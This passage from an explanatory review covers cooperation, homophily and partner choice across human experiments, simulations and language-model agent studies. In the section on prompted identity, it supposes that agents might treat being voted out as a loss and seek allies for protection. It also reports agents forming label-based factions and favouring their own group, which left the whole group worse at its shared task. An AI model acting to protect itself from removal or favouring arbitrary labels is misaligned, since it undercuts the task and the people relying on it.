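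Chiang and Takahashi (2011), in *Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity*, found a related advantage in partial mixing. In their simulations, people who have received help pass it on to someone else. Cooperation had a secure advantage in networks that strongly linked people with the same behaviour, but some links between people who behaved differently helped it spread further. Similarity in this model means similar behaviour, so it is less clear whether links between people with different hat colours would have the same effect.

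### What each remedy requires

The remedies make different demands on a population:

| Remedy | What it requires | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate personal reputations** | A record of how each person treats both groups | People have too little contact with outsiders to have a record |
| **Group reputations** | One standard for insiders and outsiders, and enough meetings within groups | Groups approve of refusing outsiders, or mix too much |
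| **Gains from difference** | Partners who differ in useful ways, and a steady supply of them | Cheaters can take the gains without helping |
| **Movement** | Memory of individuals, and moves made for reasons other than group | People move to join their own group, or move too often |

Some of these remedies, such as separate reputations and the gains from difference, could support one another. In the earlier example of fruit growers and beekeepers, help from the other colour saves five hours instead of three. That alone gives nobody a reason to help an outsider, but it becomes a reason if outsiders can see who has refused them. A green gardener who refuses a blue then saves one hour but risks losing five the next time she needs a beekeeper, whereas refusing another green risks only three. The larger saving therefore makes a good reputation among outsiders worth more.

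This incentive depends on people already having some contact with the other group. The networks in the 2023 experiment began with random ties, so many participants had dealt with the other party before they first chose a new partner. On an allotment where greens and blues had separated long ago, a green gardener might never have dealt with a blue. Blues would then have no record by which to judge her, and she could build one only if a blue agreed to deal with her without one.

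## Do artificial agents cooperate and separate in the same way?

In a peer-to-peer network, users' computers supply files directly to one another, so a program can cheat by downloading files without uploading any. These programs can have as little information about each other as greens and blues who separated long ago. Two programs seldom interact more than once, so engineers tried tags, which require no memory of past partners.

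### Tags in peer-to-peer networks

Griffiths (2008), in *Tags and Image Scoring for Robust Cooperation*, adapted the model of Riolo and colleagues to a network of 100 agents, each with 49 fixed neighbours. Griffiths let tolerance fall slightly below zero, a change that had almost eliminated cooperation when Roberts and Sherratt made it. The agents still cooperated when tags and tolerances mutated once in a hundred births, but they donated much less at the original rate of once in ten. This fits the argument of Riolo and colleagues that Roberts and Sherratt's version produced new cheaters unusually often.

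Tags did not protect the network against permanent cheaters, whose offspring also cheated. When cheaters made up 10 per cent of the population, agents soon helped in fewer than 10 per cent of interactions. Griffiths therefore added a reputation score that rises when an agent helps and falls when it refuses. Each agent estimated its neighbours' combined score from the few actions it could observe, and even these estimates reduced the damage.

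Griffiths describes an earlier design by David Hales and Bruce Edmonds in which a program's list of neighbours served as its tag. A program that copied a more successful one adopted its connections, so copying a tag changed whom the program met as well as whom it helped. The design worked well in simulations, but they contained no cheaters.

### Learning from the partners one meets

Agents in these networks copy each other, whereas a reinforcement learning agent tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a high reward. The learners in *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* had to choose partners for a social dilemma. They came to rely on visible traits that correlated with being a good partner, instead of the traits that made someone a good partner. They discriminated less when they trained in a less biased population, and when they had a form of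 memory.

Partner choice also affects whether learners cooperate at all. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) worked out how in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*. In their model, each learner plays several rounds, cooperating with some probability. It then adjusts that probability by policy gradient, which strengthens each action according to the rewards that followed it. The payoffs are those of a donation game with c added to each, so that none is negative.

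The learners do not choose when to leave. One of four fixed rules decides for them:

- stay only if both partners cooperated
- stay only if both cheated
- always stay
- always switch

Under the last two rules, everyone learns to cheat. A learner's action does not affect whom it meets next or how its partners behave, so cheating saves c in every round.

The first rule, often called "out-for-tat", makes a learner's next partner depend on its own action. Suppose that there are two rounds, and that the learners' probabilities of cooperating have mean μ and variance V. A learner that cheats in the first round gets a random new partner, who cooperates with probability μ. A learner that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too. Partners who have just cooperated tend to be more cooperative than average, so the learner's second-round partner cooperates with probability μ + V. Cooperating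 in the first round therefore brings an extra bV in the second. It still costs c in each round, so learners become more cooperative on average if

bV > 2c

For example, if half of the learners cooperate 90 per cent of the time and half 10 per cent, μ is 0.5 and V is 0.16. Cooperating in the first round raises the chance of a cooperative partner in the second from 0.50 to 0.66, and b must be more than 12.5 times c. Variation in the population is necessary because if all learners cooperated exactly half of the time, V would be zero, a new partner would be as good as the old one, and a learner would gain nothing by keeping anybody. In the terms used for assortment, V is the gap between a cooperator's and a cheater's chance of meeting a cooperator in the second round.

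The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most a quarter, so with two rounds b has to be at least eight times c. The required ratio is lower in longer games because a good partner provides benefits over more rounds.

Keeping pairs of cheaters together works just as well over two rounds. A learner that cheats may have to stay with a partner who also cheated, and its partner in the second round cooperates with probability μ − V.

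Learning can create the variation that partner choice depends on. Russell and colleagues simulated 1,000 learners with b = 3 and c = 0.1. Under both rules that sort partners by conduct, the population split into one cluster that cooperated and one that cheated. The starting variance was 0.05, slightly less than the 0.067 that the formula requires, so chance differences in learners' experiences probably supplied the rest. When every learner began by cooperating half the time, a cooperative cluster formed only if each experience changed behaviour a lot. With small changes, learners stayed too similar for partner choice to help them.

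### Language models that choose contacts

These learners have no tags, so the population can divide only by how its members behave. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have by contrast learned from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about groups and who gets on with whom. They become agents when software uses their answers as decisions.

In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) had the language models Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 4 Scout and Claude 3 Haiku build social networks. Each new member saw 50 random existing members and chose three as contacts. When it saw only how many contacts each one had, it chose the most popular. In other runs, it also saw one attribute of each, such as gender, age or political orientation, and was told its own.

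All four models then chose members with the same attribute more often. With two categories, such as liberals and conservatives, there are four types of tie, and each would make up a quarter of the total if the attribute had no effect. For most attributes, the two same-category types each made up 40 to 50 per cent. Political orientation separated the networks most, and gender and education least. GPT-4o Mini produced almost complete separation for nearly every attribute, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the weakest bias on average.

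The prompt probably encouraged this, because it stated the model's own attribute and offered popularity as the only other basis for choosing. The agents also played no game, so the study shows whom they choose to meet but not whom they would help.

Agents on a social media site have more information to use when choosing partners. In *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) studied a year of activity on Chirper.ai, where language-model agents write all the posts and decide whom to follow. They analysed about 20,000 English-language agents and 820,000 follow ties. The agents ran on a changing mixture of models. GPT-4o Mini scored each agent's weekly posts from 0 (most masculine style) to 100 (most feminine).

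In every week of the year, agents followed others with similar scores more often than chance would produce. This could happen because agents chose similar accounts or because they grew more like the accounts they followed, just as colours can separate because people move or because they copy their neighbours. In the first eight weeks, agents chose similar accounts. A difference of one standard deviation in score reduced the odds of a new tie by 17.5 per cent. This preference disappeared and weakly reversed in the middle of the year, then returned towards the end. Between weeks 33 and 48, agents' style became more like that of the accounts they followed.

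The scores may measure interests as well as gender. In one example, an agent that wrote about extreme sports scored 20. If sports enthusiasts followed one another, their network would show "gender" homophily even if gendered style played no part in their choices. Fadaei and colleagues did not systematically analyse what the posts were about, so they could not separate the effect of shared interests from that of gendered style.

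### Factions with no cheaters to avoid

Agents in both networks have nothing to gain or lose, so neither network can be used to test whether separation affects cooperation. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 9 to 25 agents a shared task. The agents ran on open-weight (downloadable) models from up to five families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least 75 per cent of the votes. In another, they repeatedly voted to remove a member until only a few remained. Each round, every agent voted and messaged two others of its choice.

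The agents succeeded or failed together. No agent gained by supporting its own model family, and the instructions set no penalty for being voted out.

Del Giudice and colleagues looked for factions by recording how often the recipient of a message cast the sender's vote in the next round. They then compared the resulting clusters with the agents' labels, on an index that is about 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. These are the ranges over different group sizes and compositions:

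| What agents were told, and what the clusters were compared with | Electing a leader | Removing members |
|---|---|---|
| No labels; true families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True families; the same families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| False families; the families they were told | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| False families; true families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

The agents mostly followed the labels they saw, whether or not those labels were true. They also followed colour labels such as teal and coral, so the reputation of a particular model family cannot explain the result. The index reached 0.95 in one set of nine-agent games with colour labels.

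Visible labels made the groups worse at their task. On average, labelled groups took 30 per cent more rounds and generated 55 per cent more text, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent. In a version with difficult science questions, labelled groups were also about a tenth less likely to answer correctly.

In a donation game, an agent that refuses to help outsiders saves the cost of helping, c, and may avoid helping cheaters. In the games these agents played, supporting another family's candidate required no sacrifice, and nobody could profit by accepting support and withholding it. The bias therefore saved agents nothing and protected nobody from cheating, and it left everyone worse off.

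Labels could have helped the agents agree sooner, for example if they had all decided to elect someone from the largest family. Instead they tended to agree with their own family, and factions were about as strong when the families were equal in size as when one was larger.

Factions in the game of removing members could have a different explanation. A model trained on human writing might treat being voted out as a loss, even if its instructions do not describe it as one, and might seek allies for protection. That could explain why factions were stronger in this game than in the election, but not why they also formed in the election and among agents answering questions.

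The simplest remedy in this study was to hide the labels from the agents but let the software that coordinated them keep using the information. In the experiment with separate reputations, the remedy was to give Democrats and Republicans more information about individuals. Those participants had money at stake and needed to know who would treat them well, whereas agents who all want the same outcome need such information less.

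### Labels, stakes and observed behaviour

Agents may also treat labels differently when generosity requires a sacrifice. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in societies that usually had eight agents, split into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. It then made a series of one-off decisions. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to its own group's candidate minus the points it gave to the outsider.

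When agents had to give all ten points away and knew nothing about past rounds, a label alone often produced strong favouritism. Favouritism exceeded three points in twelve of the OpenAI models, with a median of about six. When agents could keep points for themselves, the median among these models fell to about two. GPT-5.6 Terra's score, for example, fell from 9.6 to 2.3.

What agents had seen in the first ten rounds then mattered more, adding about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Agents also favoured strangers who carried the label but had not taken part in those rounds.

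To find out why, Chen replaced the real history with scripted ones. Agents could keep points in these tests, and they saw the candidates' names but not their labels:

| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split equally | Own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 |
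| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most of the agents copied whatever their group had done, even when this meant favouring outsiders. Chen concludes that their favouritism is conformity to observed behaviour rather than loyalty to a group. The first few moves can therefore matter a lot. In unscripted societies, GPT-6 Astra agents almost always split the points equally from the start, so they saw equal splits and kept making them, but they favoured their own group when the script showed others doing so. Claude Opus 5.5 is a partial exception because it copied generosity towards outsiders much more readily than favouritism.

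The agents also responded to how individuals had treated them. In another script, groups favoured their own members, but one candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy to the agent and an outsider had been generous. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, and the four smallest gave more to their own group. Labels still had some influence when Chen displayed them. GPT-4.1 went from favouring the outsider by 1.6 points to favouring its own group by 0.5.

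Agents also based decisions to leave a group on how its members had treated them. In 14 of the 15 models, between 92 and 100 per cent of agents gave up three of their ten points to leave a group whose members had repeatedly mistreated them. Agents who had been treated well seldom left, even if they could join a richer group for free. But agents used labels to judge individuals they didn't know. After changing groups, they usually favoured strangers with their new label over strangers with their old one.

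These findings depend on how the prompt is worded. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose almost eliminated the effect of history in some smaller and medium-sized models, so Chen makes the strongest claims only for nine of the more capable ones.

Cooperating in the test decisions also produces no net gain, because the giver loses one point for each point the recipient gains (b = c). The assortment condition, rb > c, therefore cannot hold even when r is 1. The study is good evidence about what makes agents favour a group, but it cannot show whether their favouritism would protect cooperation from cheaters.

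Conformity could help explain the factions in the September study by Del Giudice and colleagues. A small initial preference for one's own label might become a norm that agents see and follow as they read each other's messages over many rounds. Nobody has tested this, and the two studies used different models. Researchers could test it by replacing the opening rounds with scripted votes that ignore the labels.

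### Similar labels and similar decisions

Agents that run on the same model probably make decisions in similar ways, whatever their labels. When Del Giudice and colleagues assigned false labels, agents grouped by label and largely ignored this similarity. A cheater could exploit such agents just by claiming the right label.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that respond to the deeper similarity instead. Two people each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. Before acting, each program receives a number that measures how differently the two programs make this particular decision, but it does not see the other program's code.

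In their simplest example, a program cooperates if the number is no higher than a threshold. The number is the difference between the two programs' thresholds, plus random noise between 0 and 1 that is drawn separately for each program. Suppose that b = 3 and c = 1, and that the other program has a threshold of 1. These are the results for different thresholds of one's own:

| Own threshold | Own program helps | Other program helps | Own expected payoff |
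|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100% | 90% | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A person who reduces their program's threshold from 1 to 0.9 gains 0.2 because the program helps less often. But they lose 0.3 because the change also makes the two programs less alike, so the other program helps less often too. Neither person can gain by changing only their own program, so mutual cooperation is stable. In this example, it is stable whenever b is at least twice c.

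A cheater in a green hat can refuse to help and keep the hat. But a program's similarity score depends on the rule that decides whether it helps, so changing the rule to cheat also changes the score. This resembles a green-beard gene whose protein both identifies its bearer and provides the help.

The protection depends on how accurately similarity is measured. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator could provide the number, or that agents might see that their programs came from the same code. If an owner could change how a program behaves without changing what others see, shared code would be no more reliable than any other tag. Mutual cheating also remains stable. Two programs with thresholds of zero never cooperate, even if they are identical.

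This kind of similarity doesn't guarantee integration either. Any shared threshold above 0 and up to 1 is stable in the example, so one population might settle on 0.5 and another on 1. When members of the two populations met, the program with a threshold of 1 would help half of the time and the program with a threshold of 0.5 would never help, although both help their own kind.

Programs had difficulty learning to cooperate. In a more complicated version of the game, pairs of neural networks took turns adapting to each other, and all 26 pairs that started from scratch ended at or close to mutual cheating. When Oesterheld and colleagues first trained each network to do well against both an exact copy of itself and random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation. On average, the pairs achieved a little more than half of the possible gain from cooperating, and they lost some of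 their initial cooperation as they adapted to each other.

### Can language models stand in for people?

Many researchers simulate people with language-model agents, which are cheaper than human participants and available in large numbers. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents behave like people by comparing them with participants in an earlier experiment, who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their network neighbours. They placed nine open-weight models in the same networks with the same payoffs. The game had no tags, and players could not choose their partners.

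The models cooperated at very different rates. A version of Llama 4 came closest to the human average and also reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later levelling off. On a grid where each player had four neighbours, people cooperated 37 per cent of the time on average and this model's agents 29 per cent. The researchers chose the model for the main analysis because it fitted best, so its closeness to the human average is weaker evidence that the agents behave like people than it appears.

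Individual agents behaved much less like people. In three of the four network conditions, they differed from one another far less than people did. They also adjusted differently to their neighbours. On the grid, after cheating, agents' response to cooperative neighbours followed the opposite trend from people's. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random improved the match with people in some respects but did not correct the agents' decision rules.

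This limits what we can learn about people from the studies of labels and factions. A language-model population might separate at a realistic rate for reasons that do not apply to people, or respond differently than people would to a change in what it could see. The agents' lack of variety is a particular problem for simulating partner choice, because in the two-round formula of Russell and colleagues, the gain from keeping a cooperative partner is proportional to the variance in individual cooperation rates. On the grid, the standard deviation of these rates was 0.17 among people and 0.07 among the agents, so the variance was about six times as large among people. A simulation with these agents could therefore greatly underestimate how much people gain by leaving cheaters.
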